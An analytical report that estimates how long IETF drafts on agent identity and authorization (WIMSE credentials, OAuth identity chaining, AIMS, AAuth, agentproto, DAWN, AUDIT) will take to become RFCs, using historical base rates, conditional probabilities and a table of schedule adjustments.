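Five of the ten expired drafts on the OAuth list were attempts to do roughly what DPoP does. One of DPoP's authors, writing on the blog self issued, called the route to publication a "Long and Winding Road" and listed earlier efforts going back to OAuth 1.0. DPoP took four and a half years from its own first draft, but more than nine from the 2014 architecture draft. The group did publish an alternative based on TLS certificates in February 2020. The question about delegation across organisations is when any document will do the job. Several competing drafts give it more chances to succeed, but the time since the successful draft's first version will understate how long the whole effort took.

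### W3C, the OpenID Foundation and ISO

Moving the work to another standards body would probably not save much time. The W3C published its first working draft of WebAuthn, which lets people log in to websites with a cryptographic key instead of a password, in May 2016 and the finished Recommendation in March 2019. This took just under three years, even though the W3C started from specifications that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, had already written.

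The OpenID Foundation's FAPI 2.0 security profile, a stricter way of using OAuth for services such as banking, went from a first Implementer's Draft in 2021 to a Final Specification in February 2025, although the foundation's review period is only 60 days. ISO's procedures offer committees schedules of 18, 24 or 36 months, but the OAuth 2.1 dates show that planned schedules can be very unreliable.

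One example per organisation is too few to rank them. The examples suggest that reaching agreement, which every consensus body has to do, takes most of the time, and that differences in the final procedure matter less.

### Choosing a reference class

For an OAuth extension that a working group has just adopted, the best starting point is to multiply the share of Huitema's sample that went from adoption to RFC within a given time by 77%, the share of completed OAuth drafts that became RFCs. The result is the chance that the draft will be an RFC by then.

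| Years after adoption | Share of Huitema's 17 RFCs published by then | Chance for a newly adopted draft |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 23% |
| 3 | 59% | 45% |
| 4 | 88% | 68% |
| 5 | 100% | 77% |

The chance passes 50% a little after three years, compared with 2 years and 8 months for the successful documents alone. This assumes that OAuth drafts move as fast as other IETF drafts did before 2018. The OAuth cases fit that assumption reasonably well, except for OAuth 2.1, which would already be slower than almost all of the sample. If no group has adopted an extension, the forecaster also has to allow for the wait for adoption and a substantial chance that it never happens. That wait averaged about seven months in Huitema's sample, excluding the document that moved to the Independent Stream.

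Token Binding, a way of tying web credentials to a particular connection, is a better comparison for a new protocol. It took almost four years from first draft to RFC, and an eight-page companion document took more than three. Its authors told Huitema that the biggest setbacks came at the start, when they presented the work to two existing groups before the area directors decided that it needed a new one. They then had to hold a "birds of a feather" session and get a group chartered, and some companies had lost interest by the end. The proposed protocol for communication between agents was at the same early stage in July 2026. TLS 1.3, which encrypts most web traffic, had an established group from its first day and still took 4 years and 4 months, partly because researchers and companies tested it so heavily.

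Four years from first draft is therefore a sensible starting estimate for a new protocol that succeeds, and the estimated chance of success should be below 77% until a group exists. The workload credentials fall between a new protocol and a small extension. They define new formats, which makes them more like a protocol, but an established group has already adopted them, so the time remaining should be estimated from the adoption date.

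The agent architecture document is different because it mostly explains how to combine existing parts. The informational RFCs in Huitema's sample took between 15 months and a little over four years from first draft, with a median of about 3 years and 3 months. One of them described CUBIC, a method of controlling network congestion that major operating systems had already used for years, and it still took almost three and a half years. Its authors told Huitema that it had not been a high priority, since the software already worked.

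## Reading the state of the current drafts

A base rate gives every newly adopted draft the same chance of becoming an RFC within three years. To forecast a particular draft, it also helps to know how long its working group has had it and what stage it has reached. Most of the IETF's work on agent identity is in the WIMSE and OAuth groups, and their public records usually show both.

### WIMSE against its own schedule

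The IETF chartered the WIMSE working group in March 2024. The group's charter lists six submissions to the IESG, with target dates from November 2024 to July 2026. The table shows slippage, measured from the end of the target month to the date the work was done, or to 4 December 2026 if the work is unfinished.

| Planned submission | Target | Latest state | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing practices for delivering tokens to workloads | November 2024 | Reached an area director by July 2026 | About 19 months |
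| Token format and its use between services | March 2025 | Credentials draft still with the group | At least 20 months |
| Rules for converting between OAuth's standard access tokens and WIMSE tokens | March 2025 | No group draft in June 2026 | At least 20 months |
| Rules for converting between SPIFFE identities and OAuth | March 2025 | No group draft in June 2026 | At least 20 months |
| Protocol for exchanging tokens at security boundaries | November 2025 | No group draft in June 2026 | At least 12 months |
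| Architecture | July 2026 | Authors asked for last call in July | Probably at least 4 months |

Only the practices document has a final figure. The other figures will grow until the group submits or abandons the work, so averaging the column would understate the delay. The charter originally described the practices document more narrowly, as guidance for Kubernetes, a system for running software in data centres.

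The group had eight months to submit the practices document and took about 27, more than three times as long. Applying the same multiple to the architecture, which had 28 months, would put its submission in 2032, which is hard to believe because its authors already want a last call. Adding the practices document's 19-month delay to the architecture's target instead gives early 2028, which is more plausible but still relies on a single finished document. Neither method works for the three exchange documents, because the group had not adopted a draft for any of them.

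Part of the delay to the token documents came from reorganising them. One document originally covered the credential and every way of using it, and a session on splitting it was on the IETF agenda for WIMSE in November 2025. The credentials draft now defines only the credential. Three companion drafts describe how a program proves that it holds the matching private key:

- **Mutual TLS:** both programs authenticate with certificates when they open an encrypted connection.
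- **Proof token:** the calling program adds a signed token that is valid for minutes or seconds. Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token*, tie this token to the credential and the address of the request, so a thief can't easily reuse it elsewhere.
- **HTTP signatures:** the program signs parts of the request itself. Salowey and Sheffer (2026), in *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures*, designed this for traffic that passes through intermediaries able to read or change it. In April they listed one implementation, a proof of concept.

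The proof token and HTTP signatures serve much the same purpose. The group is specifying both, which avoids a choice between them but leaves more text to finish.

### What happened by IETF 127

By July 2026 the credentials draft was in working group last call. Its authors told the group that the comments concerned details and that they planned to finish before IETF 127, the November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF minutes record the same plan for the proof token draft, although it had progressed little since March.

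The meeting ran from 14 to 20 November. Campbell and colleagues posted a new version of the credentials draft on 30 October that lists 23 changes. Most are clarifications, but the new version also adds a procedure for checking a token and removes one way of distributing keys. On 4 December, the IETF's database still listed the draft as a "WG Document" with no shepherd. If finishing meant submission to the IESG, Campbell and colleagues missed their date.

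The database doesn't reliably show whether the last call succeeded. In June, the IETF list of WIMSE documents also showed the draft as a "WG Document", and the chairs' July slides marked it "LAST CALL". Either the chairs never entered the last call in the database or they changed the status back afterwards. The recent revision and the missing shepherd are more informative, and suggest that people are actively working on the text but are not close to submitting it.

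The companion drafts were active too. By 30 October, the HTTP signatures draft had reached version 08, up from 04 on the July slides, and the mutual TLS and identifier drafts had also been updated that month. The architecture draft had not changed since 6 July. One of the group's chairs explained at the July meeting that the architecture follows the other documents, so it will probably be among the last to finish.

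### What a draft's age implies

Suppose T is the time from adoption to publication, and F(t) is the chance that a newly adopted draft becomes an RFC within t years. If a draft is still unpublished at age t, the chance that it becomes an RFC within the next s years is:

**P(T ≤ t+s | T > t) = (F(t+s) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))**

The numerator is the chance that a draft is published between ages t and t+s. The denominator is the chance that a draft is still unpublished at age t, counting drafts that will never be published.

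WIMSE adopted the original combined document in 2024, so the credentials draft is at least two years old. The base rate gives F(2) = 23% and F(3) = 45%. For a draft that is exactly two years old, the chance of publication within another year is:

(0.45 − 0.23) / (1 − 0.23) = 0.22 / 0.77 = 29%

If the draft is two and a half years old, interpolating between the yearly figures gives 34%. Either way, the chance is well below the 45% for a new draft's first three years, because that figure includes drafts published in under two years.

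The chance that the draft will never be published has also risen, from 23% when it was new to 0.23 / 0.77 = 30% after two years without publication. The 30% figure covers both drafts that groups have abandoned and drafts they are still revising, so it is probably too high for a draft with a new version from October.

The formula is less useful for very old drafts. OAuth 2.1 has been a group document for about five years or more, and none of the 17 RFCs behind the base rate took longer than five years from adoption. F therefore stays at 77% from then on, and because the sample is small, the formula gives OAuth 2.1 no chance of ever being published. For a draft this old, a forecaster has to rely on its stage instead. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists version 15 of the OAuth 2.1 draft, dated 2 March 2026. Minutes of a meeting two weeks later show the group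 still debating which protections to require (IETF, 2026).

### What reaching last call changes

A draft in last call is nearly complete, and its group thinks it is worth finishing. The 29% estimate for the credentials draft doesn't account for this.

Bayes' rule is one way to include a draft's current status in the forecast. A 29% probability equals odds of 0.29 to 0.71, or 0.41. Suppose that 80% of the two-year-old drafts that will be published within a year have already reached last call, compared with 25% of the others. Reaching last call then multiplies the odds by 0.80 / 0.25 = 3.2, which raises them to 1.31, or a probability of 57%.

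The 80% and 25% are guesses, because there appears to be no published measurement of either. The probability would be 45% if last call only doubled the odds and 67% if it multiplied them by five.

Two recent drafts provide a rough check. In November 2025, OAuth's identity chaining draft was in last call and waiting for shepherds (IETF, 2025). It had IESG approval by August 2026, about nine months later. The WIMSE practices draft moved more slowly. Its last call was also on the agenda in November 2025, the chairs still listed it as in last call in March 2026, and by July it had only reached an area director.

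If the credentials draft took nine months from July 2026 to reach IESG approval, it would be approved around April 2027 and published that summer, after three or four months of editing. If it instead took eight months to reach an area director, as the practices draft did, it would get there in March 2027. It would then be published in October 2027 if review and editing took seven months, roughly the average in the 2018 sample, or in April 2028 if they took 13 months, as they did for DPoP. The first two paths end before the deadline of 31 December 2027, but all three assume that the other documents the credentials draft needs are ready.

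Three of its essential references are unfinished and could delay publication: mutual TLS, the workload identifier and a revised guide to the token format. According to the minutes of the IETF's *WIMSE Working Group Meeting* (2025), one participant in July 2025 wanted quick work on the identifier because other documents relied on it. The identifier was still a draft 15 months later.

If each of the three had an independent 93% chance of being ready in time, the chance that all three would be ready would be 0.93³, or about 80%. The outcomes are actually related, and the base rate already includes some delays of this kind, so the adjustment should be modest. Multiplying 57% by 80% gives about 45%, which is a reasonable starting estimate for the question about workload credentials. Submission to the IESG by spring 2027 would justify raising it.

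### AIMS, from first draft to adoption

The agent architecture draft has moved quickly so far. Kasselman and three co-authors published the first version at the start of March 2026. By July they had added authors from OpenAI and Okta and changed the abstract from proposing "a model" to describing "best practices". At the July meeting they asked WIMSE to adopt the draft, and the group had done so by 9 September, according to the IETF's record.

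That took about six months, compared with an average of seven in the 2018 sample, so the speed of adoption was not unusual. The draft also had advantages. Kasselman is one of WIMSE's two chairs, although the other chair announced the call for adoption, and at least one of the draft's supporters at the meeting was a co-author. The support is still a good sign, but a forecaster shouldn't count every supporter as independent.

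AIMS combines workload credentials from SPIFFE and WIMSE with OAuth tokens. It also adds shared signals, a set of OpenID Foundation specifications that let one system notify another of a security event, such as a revoked session. If the woman in the Lisbon example revoked her travel agent's permission, the booking service could receive a signal before the token expired.

DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, explains that the main specification for shared signals leaves many choices to implementers. Two companies can therefore both support it and still need to agree on details before revocation works between them. An additional profile to narrow these choices was due for a member vote by 10 October.

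Kasselman and colleagues combine existing standards without defining a new protocol, so their draft has the same gaps as those standards. One large gap is in the credentials draft, where Campbell and colleagues assume that both workloads hold credentials from the same trust domain. They provide no way to discover another domain's keys, so the operator must set up that trust in advance through a separate secure channel. A booking service that has never dealt with the agent's maker has no such arrangement. An individual proposal for discovering trust domains was presented in July, but WIMSE had not adopted it then.

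People also disagreed in July about whether an agent is a workload. One participant opposed adoption because, in his view, the draft conflated definitions, and another asked whether the draft could separate agents from workloads. A third said that not all agents are workloads, and asked whether a program that has only a client identifier and a shared secret counts as one. The group could adopt the draft without settling this, but will probably have to settle it before last call, because the answer determines which agents the advice covers.

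The draft is only three months past adoption, so the conditional formula barely changes the estimate. The deadline for the forecasting question, 31 December 2028, is 2.3 years after adoption. Interpolating the base rate gives about a 30% chance of publication by then. Informational documents may take about six months less, which would raise the chance to about 40%, but the dispute over definitions and the unfinished references are reasons to stay nearer 30%.

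### OAuth drafts for crossing between organisations

The most advanced of the OAuth drafts is identity chaining, which DeCock describes as a combination of token exchange and an existing way of requesting tokens. It standardizes the two-stage exchange that Kasselman and colleagues recommend for crossing between organisations. One company's server sends the other's a signed, short-lived grant that carries the user's identity and permission, but the companies still have to decide whom to trust. DeCock writes in the heading that the specification "Reaches Proposed Standard Status" and, more accurately, in the text that it has IESG approval and is on track to become a Proposed Standard. At that stage the main uncertainty is how long editing will take, so the conditional formula based on age is no longer suitable.

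The identity assertion grant, or ID-JAG, narrows the same idea to companies whose applications share a login provider. The provider exchanges evidence of an employee's login for a grant for another application, so the employee doesn't need to approve every connection. This suits an office agent that needs to read a company's files and calendar. It is less useful for the Lisbon trip because the woman and the hotel probably don't share a login provider. At the July WIMSE meeting, a speaker argued that ID-JAG also didn't solve the problem of an agent working while its user is away. Participants suggested moving that discussion to the OAuth group and building on identity chaining instead.

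Transaction tokens work inside one trust domain. When the booking service receives a request, it may pass it to separate internal systems for prices, payments and room allocation. A transaction token gives each system a signed record of who started the request, its purpose and its details. The draft had reached version 11 by 30 July 2026, three years after its first version.

An individual proposal would connect transaction tokens to identity chaining. The company's authorization server would read the internal token, remove details a partner shouldn't see and issue a grant for the partner's server, so the original token would never leave the company. The proposal could make the handover from the booking service to the hotel easier, but it is much less mature than either draft it builds on.

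Client ID metadata documents help a service handle an application it has never seen before. Normally, an application registers with an authorization server and receives an identifier. Under this draft, the identifier is a web address where the application publishes its name and other technical details, which the server can look up on first contact. An agent then doesn't have to register separately with each service, but the draft doesn't show that the agent's maker is honest. At a March 2026 meeting, participants were still suggesting additional guidance and a change to how the draft handles keys.

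A newer individual draft, the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, deals with human approval. If the hotel agent tried to book the €1,400 suite, the hotel could reject the request and return a signed description of the booking. The woman would approve or refuse that booking through an authorization server. If she approved, the agent would receive a token valid only for that booking. The agent could not show her a €700 room and then use her approval to buy the suite, because the hotel would check the token against the booking it had described. DeCock considers the problem important, but as of summer 2026 the draft had only recently reached the OAuth mailing list.

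DeCock cites one count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the OAuth group. In the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher, an author of the transaction tokens draft, asked how the group should decide which drafts to take up and said there was too much for one person to read. The group held more meetings in September and October. Flanagan (2026) warns in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussing a proposal at those meetings does not mean the group has accepted it.

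### Two proposals named AAuth

The two AAuth proposals need separate forecasts because they are taking different routes to standardization. Flanagan reports that Dick Hardt's version is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. Hardt edited the OAuth 2.0 standard and is an author of OAuth 2.1, so people there are likely to take his proposal seriously. But an input can be changed substantially or dropped before the foundation publishes anything. The foundation's FAPI 2.0 profile took about four years to go from its first Implementer's Draft to the final version, and Hardt's proposal appears to be at an earlier stage than that first draft.

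Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's proposal to extend OAuth is still an individual draft, so its next step is adoption by the OAuth group. If the group eventually adopts ten of the 70 individual drafts and this one has average prospects, it has a 14% chance of adoption. Going by the base rate, it would then have a 45% chance of becoming an RFC within three years. The combined chance is about 6%, with the three years counted from adoption.

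The ten adoptions are an assumption, and a draft that gets a lot of attention should have better prospects than average. But the combined chance would still be below 23% unless the chance of adoption exceeded 50%. Flanagan reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at IETF 127, in the OAuth and WIMSE sessions and at a separate session on a proposal called AUDIT. That shows wide interest in the problem, but a forecaster can't infer from it which proposal will benefit.

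### The drafts in December 2026

The table shows the latest stage on record for each draft. A plus sign marks a minimum age, counted from the earliest clear record of group work. Some of these drafts may be considerably older. The last column gives the next event that should change a forecast.

| Document | Months in the group | Latest recorded stage | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WIMSE** | | | |
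| Workload identity practices | 13+ | Area director's review, July | IETF-wide last call |
| Workload credentials | 24+ | New version in October after last call; still with the group on 4 December | Shepherd's summary and submission to the IESG |
| Workload proof token | 24+ | Version 02, August | Working group last call |
| HTTP signatures | 24+ | Version 08, October; chairs had planned a last call after July | Submission to the IESG |
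| Mutual TLS | 24+ | Version 03, October | Working group last call |
| Workload identifier | 13+ | Version 04, October | Working group last call |
| WIMSE architecture | 32+ | Version 08, July | Working group last call |
| AI agent authentication and authorization (AIMS) | 3 | Adopted by September | Agreement on which agents it covers, then last call |
| **OAuth** | | | |
| Identity chaining | 13+ | IESG approval by August | Editing and publication |
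| Identity assertion grant (ID-JAG) | 4+ | Under discussion, July | Working group last call |
| Transaction tokens | 41 from first draft | Version 11, July | IESG approval |
| Client ID metadata documents | 9+ | Under discussion, March | Working group last call |
| OAuth 2.1 | 60+ | Version 15, March | Submission to the IESG, due December 2026 |
| **Not adopted by an IETF group** | | | |
| AAuth (Hardt) | None | Input to OpenID Foundation work | An OpenID draft based on it |
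| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | None | Individual draft | Call for adoption |

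## What speeds up or stalls a standards group

A draft that adds a small feature to a protocol every browser supports may have much better prospects than one of the same age and stage that needs hundreds of people to agree on what an agent is. Forecasters can check how broad a draft's scope is, whether its terms are agreed, whether it relies on unfinished documents, whether people are willing to review it, whether it has rival proposals or existing implementations, and how much security analysis its design needs. The evidence on each factor comes from a few cases, so most adjustments to a forecast are a matter of judgement.

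### Two RFCs from 2018

In the 2018 sample, TLS 1.3, the encryption protocol, was standardized slowly and RFC 8441 quickly, though they were published less than six weeks apart. RFC 8441 lets browsers use WebSockets (two-way connections for things like live chat) over HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's basic protocol.

| | TLS 1.3 | RFC 8441 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 160 pages | 8 pages |
| Working group drafts | 29 | 8 |
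| First draft to IETF-wide last call | 3 years 10 months | 7 months |
| Last call to IESG approval | 5 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Approval to publication | 5 months | 3 months |
| Total | 4 years 4 months | 11 months |

Almost all of the difference arose before the last call. According to Huitema, participants in the TLS group built and tested several implementations, and researchers formally verified the design, proving mathematically that it had certain security properties. Deployment tests then exposed problems when the specification was almost ready. For example, some network equipment dropped connections that used the new version, so the group made the new version's opening messages look like those of TLS 1.2. Late changes like this add text to review and software to retest.

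TLS 1.3 took a year longer than the average IETF document in the sample. Some of that extra year must be due to the document's length, so nine months is a more reasonable allowance for security analysis alone.

RFC 8441 took 29 months less than the average, but it was the fastest protocol specification in the sample, so a typical small extension should save much less time. Short documents can still take years. A 13-page description of use cases for a new routing method took more than four years, and participants told Huitema that the adoption of the routing standards had been very contentious.

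### The agentproto session

The proposal for an agent communication protocol had already changed considerably by the time of its formal session. Cullen Jennings and Jonathan Rosenberg held a side meeting at the IETF's November 2025 gathering in Montreal (Jennings, *Agentic AI communications*, IETF, 2026). In January, Raggett (2026) circulated a plan that included a protocol for agents to work together. A likely baseline was Agent2Agent (A2A), a vendor specification now at the Linux Foundation. By July the proponents wanted a new "session" layer underneath both A2A and MCP, and a framework document to explain how this layer fits with standards for identity, discovery and data transport.

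Presenters from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba argued in Vienna on 23 July 2026 that existing protocols provide parts of the coordination agents need but don't keep track of an agent's shared context when a connection breaks or a user interrupts. One example was a business trip on which the user says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The cancellation has to reach the right agents at several companies, and perhaps interrupt a large data transfer, without disturbing the rest of the booking.

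The IETF's attendance list has 368 names. The chairs asked eight questions by show of hands, and the IETF's draft minutes give these results:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
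| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Will you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Will you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The votes on scope and on forming a group look contradictory. If the same 210 or so people answered both questions, at least 68 of them voted for a group with "this charter" after rejecting the charter's scope. They presumably expected someone to rewrite the scope. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the proponents, warned against reading "is it correct" as "is it complete", so some of the 124 who rejected the scope may have wanted a broader one. But most recorded comments on scope asked for a smaller or more clearly defined one.

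Some people doubted that the new layer was needed. Richard Barnes thought it looked like a problem for applications, and asked for an example of a similar session layer in a simpler setting. The minutes record no example in reply. Maxwell Gerber pointed out that MCP was about to remove sessions in its next version. A supporter replied that this didn't matter to a layer underneath MCP, and Rosenberg argued that MCP's difficulties with sessions were evidence that a new protocol was needed.

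People who otherwise supported the work disagreed about the framework document. Ted Hardie wanted it written first, so that the MCP and A2A communities would not see the new protocol as a replacement for theirs. He suggested describing the work as passing context between several parties across trust boundaries. Stephen Farrell thought it might be best to drop the framework. Eliot Lear called frameworks a risk and mentioned an earlier one that arguably nobody had deployed, but he thought one or two usable building blocks would be worth having.

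Farrell's larger worry was security. He said the authorization information agents would pass around is very complicated, and nobody had shown a protocol could handle it safely. He suggested waiting until someone outside the IETF produced a proof of concept, then filling the gaps. Jennings agreed that some uses might not be possible with reasonable security today, but saw this as a reason to bring the work to the IETF, which is strict about security and privacy. If Jennings is right, the group could spend years on analysis, as the TLS group did. Following Farrell's advice would delay the start but might shorten the work afterwards.

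The low number of willing implementers, 42, is a bad sign, although the question was added late and only 110 people answered it. Forty-two would be plenty if they worked on the software that most agents use. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities, which already manage sessions and context at scale, would rebuild their systems on a new IETF layer. Brian Trammell gave the best answer. He suggested that the group could define the meaning of a context identifier that A2A and others could add to their existing protocols, which would be a much smaller project. One of the presenters said that someone from MCP had proposed a change to the charter, which suggests some willingness to cooperate.

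After the session, the organisers planned a new mailing list and a revised scope. There is no clear record of an approved charter since then. In October, another group's charter listed AGENTPROTO as an example of an AI working group. AGENTPROTO may have formed by then, or people may only have expected it to form, so a forecaster should treat it as unchartered until the IESG's approval appears.

### DAWN gets a charter

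DAWN, a proposal for how software finds agents, had its first session two days before agentproto's and met similar objections. It has since become a working group, mainly by cutting its scope.

The IETF proposal *Discovery of Agents Workloads and named Entities* listed tasks, workloads, endpoints, services and AI agents as possible entities. According to IETF minutes (2026), Rosenberg told the session that discovery across the whole internet was unsolvable and that the group should pick one kind of thing to find. Jennings said people understood "within collaborating organizations" differently and had to agree on how large a network they meant before the charter could progress. Others argued that a discovery system had to address trust because some agents would be malicious. Éric Vyncke, the area director, insisted on a narrow scope but was unsure at the end of the session whether a group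 would be formed.

The proposal then moved quickly, and on 24 August Vyncke reported that the mailing list had agreed on a text. A week later another IESG member, Roman Danyliw, blocked the proposal. In the IETF's ballot record for *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), he asked how "between organizations" differed from the internet, and whether a promise to "consider" confidentiality and integrity meant the group could ignore them.

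The IETF's approved charter, dated 22 October, resolves most of this. It limits discovery between organisations to cooperating parties that already have a trust relationship, and it requires integrity but no longer mentions confidentiality. It leaves out identity management and evaluating whether an agent deserves trust. In the Lisbon example, DAWN's protocol could help the travel agent find a partner company's hotel agent, but it wouldn't help the travel agent decide whether to trust a hotel agent from an unknown company.

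The IETF's *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities (dawn)* (2026) dates the proposal's entry in the database to 11 June, so the proposal took a little over four months to become a group. The protocol will take much longer. The IETF's August draft charter came with a target of December 2027 for sending the protocol to the IESG. If the group meets that target and the later steps take the average of seven months, the RFC will appear in mid-2028. If the group slips by 19 months, as WIMSE did with its practices document, the RFC will appear in early 2030.

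### AUDIT and the cost of missing a meeting

In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) writes that agents increasingly act for users across many services and organisations, which makes their actions harder to audit. In the Lisbon example, a record of delegations and interactions could show how the hotel agent came to book a €1,400 suite.

Kühlewind submitted her request on 22 May 2026, and the IETF declined it on 6 July. The request's history doesn't include a reason, but overlap with other groups may have been one. In May, Thomas Fossati had objected in an email discussion titled *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026) that AUDIT seemed to cover much of the same ground as WIMSE, OAuth and others. Kühlewind and a co-proposer had also told the OAuth group that AUDIT would probably depend on the group's work on authorization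 and delegation.

The proposers got their session in San Francisco in November. The refusal had delayed AUDIT by about four months, because the IETF meets only three times a year. The IETF's agenda for the session was more restrictive than agentproto's. It ruled out presentations of solution drafts, gave 15 minutes to three use cases and set aside half an hour for scope and the charter. There is no public sign yet of an approved charter, so AUDIT should still count as a proposal.

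### Terms, references, reviewers and rivals

Disputes about words can last longer than DAWN's did. At the agentproto session, several people asked for a definition of "AI agent". One proponent promised to define it in a later draft, while another supporter said the group would not define it because drafts already existed. If members don't agree on what a word covers, they can support the same sentence while expecting different protocols, and the disagreement comes back when someone tries to implement the standard.

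The IETF's AI Preferences group shows how long it can take to agree on terms. The group is writing a vocabulary that publishers can use to state whether AI companies may use their content. Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) describes a dispute in July 2025 over whether to include a broad category for AI use as well as training. The group's *AI Preferences Working Group Materials* show that it still planned to "hone terms" in March 2026, eight months later. This is an unusually bad case because the terms are most of what the group has to deliver.

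A document can't be published until the documents it references are finished, but the delay can be short. A five-page registration document in Huitema's sample waited about three weeks for a companion text during its final check. The wait could be far longer for a protocol that needs new OAuth features. Flanagan reports that the OAuth group spent its autumn 2026 meetings asking whether some of its long-standing assumptions still hold for software agents, while agentproto's proponents were leaving authorization decisions to that group.

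A shortage of attention can delay even simple work. One ten-page RFC in the sample recommended that systems stop using two outdated encryption methods. It waited 280 days for approval, mostly because the IESG had to decide what to do about an older RFC and, for a while, nobody was pushing the discussion. The authors' final check took another 99 days, mainly because one of them was an area director and had other duties. It is therefore encouraging that 137 people offered to write or review agentproto drafts, but volunteering takes less effort than reading a draft. The number of them who comment on the text over the next few months will be a better measure of attention.

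Rival proposals divide that attention. Before the July session, RIPE Labs, a site run by Europe's registry of internet addresses, listed MCP, A2A, the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Network Protocol as competing and overlapping, and said there were more. In May, Hood (2026) published a draft of another protocol, which would carry agent traffic without HTTP. Rivals make any one proposal less likely to succeed, as with the two AAuths, but the IETF may still publish one of them. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) reports less direct duplication between AI groups than Flanagan had expected, so a forecaster should check what two drafts do before counting them as rivals.

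### The resignation of OAuth 2.0's editor

The best-known dispute in OAuth's history had little effect on when OAuth 2.0 was published. Eran Hammer, who wrote the group's first draft, resigned as lead editor in July 2012 and took his name off the document. In a blog post, "OAuth 2.0 and the Road to Hell", he blamed a conflict between web developers and companies selling to large enterprises. The group had settled many disagreements by making features optional or leaving them to extensions. Hammer thought this made OAuth 2.0 more complex and less secure than OAuth 1.0, and that two products could follow it and still not work together.

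The RFC came out in October, three months after the resignation, with Dick Hardt as editor. The text was nearly finished by July, so other people could take it through the last steps. A resignation in the first year of a draft would probably matter more, because the group would lose the person who knew the design best while most decisions were still open.

Hammer was at least partly right about the text, since the group later had to add PKCE and DPoP to prevent attacks on OAuth 2.0. But the flexibility he disliked probably helped OAuth spread, because companies could fit it to very different systems. Many optional features are a sign that a group may publish sooner and leave some of the hard work for later documents.

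### AI tools and the supply of drafts

AI tools make drafts much easier to write. They also help with administration. Orie Steele, a chair of the agentproto session, used Claude Code to compile its draft minutes from human notes, the chat log and the slides. According to the minutes, names and affiliations still need checking against the recording.

Writing was rarely the slowest part, however. RFC 8441 is only eight pages long but took 11 months, and most of TLS 1.3's four years went on testing, analysis and agreement. AI tools could speed up some of that work too, such as by building test implementations or checking proofs. If they mainly produce more proposals, they will slow groups down, because the same people have to read them all.

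The IETF was already receiving far more drafts than it could publish in 2025. An IETF activity report (2025) counted 481 new drafts between 19 July and 1 November, or about 32 a week, along with updates to 1,114 drafts. The IETF published 61 RFCs in the same period. Half of the new drafts arrived in the four weeks before the November meeting, when reviewers were busiest. The clearest figure for 2026 is the more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the OAuth group.

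Neither figure shows how many drafts people wrote with AI. The total was also growing before AI agents were common, with Huston's counts of current drafts rising 17% between August 2020 and February 2024. There is more direct evidence of a flood on mailing lists. The W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) records that a W3C community group discussing agent identity decided to ban bots from its list after problems with them, and that the W3C was writing a policy on the use of language models. On balance, AI tools could either speed up or delay publication, so they are a reason to widen a forecast's interval without changing its median.

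### Does slow work produce better standards?

Evidence is mixed for the common claim that the IETF's slow pace produces better standards. Huitema argues that if the IETF simply rubber-stamped drafts, delays would be short but quality might suffer. TLS 1.3 supports this argument, because tests found real problems before publication. But RFC 8441 was quick, and Huitema calls it very successful, with implementations in Firefox and Chrome. OAuth 2.0 took 30 months in its working group and still needed years of security repairs.

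The document on outdated encryption is the clearest case of delay without benefit, because most of its wait for approval came from inattention. These cases are too few to show how speed and quality are related in general, but they suggest that time spent on testing improves a standard, while time spent in a queue does not. Forecasters should therefore find out what a slow group is doing. A group that is fixing problems found in tests has a fair chance of finishing, and the IESG may then approve the result quickly, as it did with TLS 1.3. A draft that nobody has touched for months may soon be abandoned.

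### Adjusting the base rate

The adjustments below apply to the median time from working group adoption to publication, which is 32 months for documents that succeed. They shouldn't simply be added up, because the causes overlap. For example, a group with a broad scope is also more likely to argue about terms. The median already includes ordinary delays, so only an unusual case justifies an adjustment. A total adjustment of more than 18 months in either direction is hard to defend.

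Two earlier OAuth extensions give a rough check on the table. PKCE was a small extension, so the table predicts 32 − 12 = 20 months, but it took 13. DPoP was an extension that introduced a new cryptographic proof, so the table predicts 32 − 12 + 9 = 29 months, but it took 41. These errors of 7 and 12 months are large enough that an adjusted forecast still needs a wide interval.

| Factor | What to look for | Adjustment | Basis |
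|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Small extension to a widely used protocol | 12 months earlier | Judgement; RFC 8441 beat the average by 29 months but was an extreme case |
| Scope | New protocol with several uses | 6 months later | Judgement; Token Binding took about 7 months longer than average |
| Terms | Members disagree about what a central term covers | 6 months later | Judgement; AI Preferences spent at least 8 months on its vocabulary |
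| Unfinished documents | An essential reference is further from publication | No earlier than the slowest reference | IETF editing practice |
| Reviewers | Few comments on the text, or nobody pushing it forward | 6 months later | Judgement; one short RFC waited 280 days for approval |
| Rival proposals | Another active draft does the same job | Halve the chance for each draft; leave the chance that any of them succeeds unchanged | Judgement |
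| Existing implementations | Several companies need the text to make their products work together | 6 months earlier | Judgement |
| Existing implementations | The software already works without a standard | None | CUBIC took almost three and a half years despite wide use |
| Security analysis | New cryptography, or a new way to pass authority between organisations | 9 months later | Judgement; TLS 1.3 took 12 months longer than average |
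| No working group yet | The proposal misses an IETF meeting | 4 months later for each meeting, before adoption | IETF calendar; AUDIT's refusal in July |
| AI tools | Many new drafts, or AI-built test implementations | Wider interval, same median | Judgement |

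## Vendor specifications and formal standards

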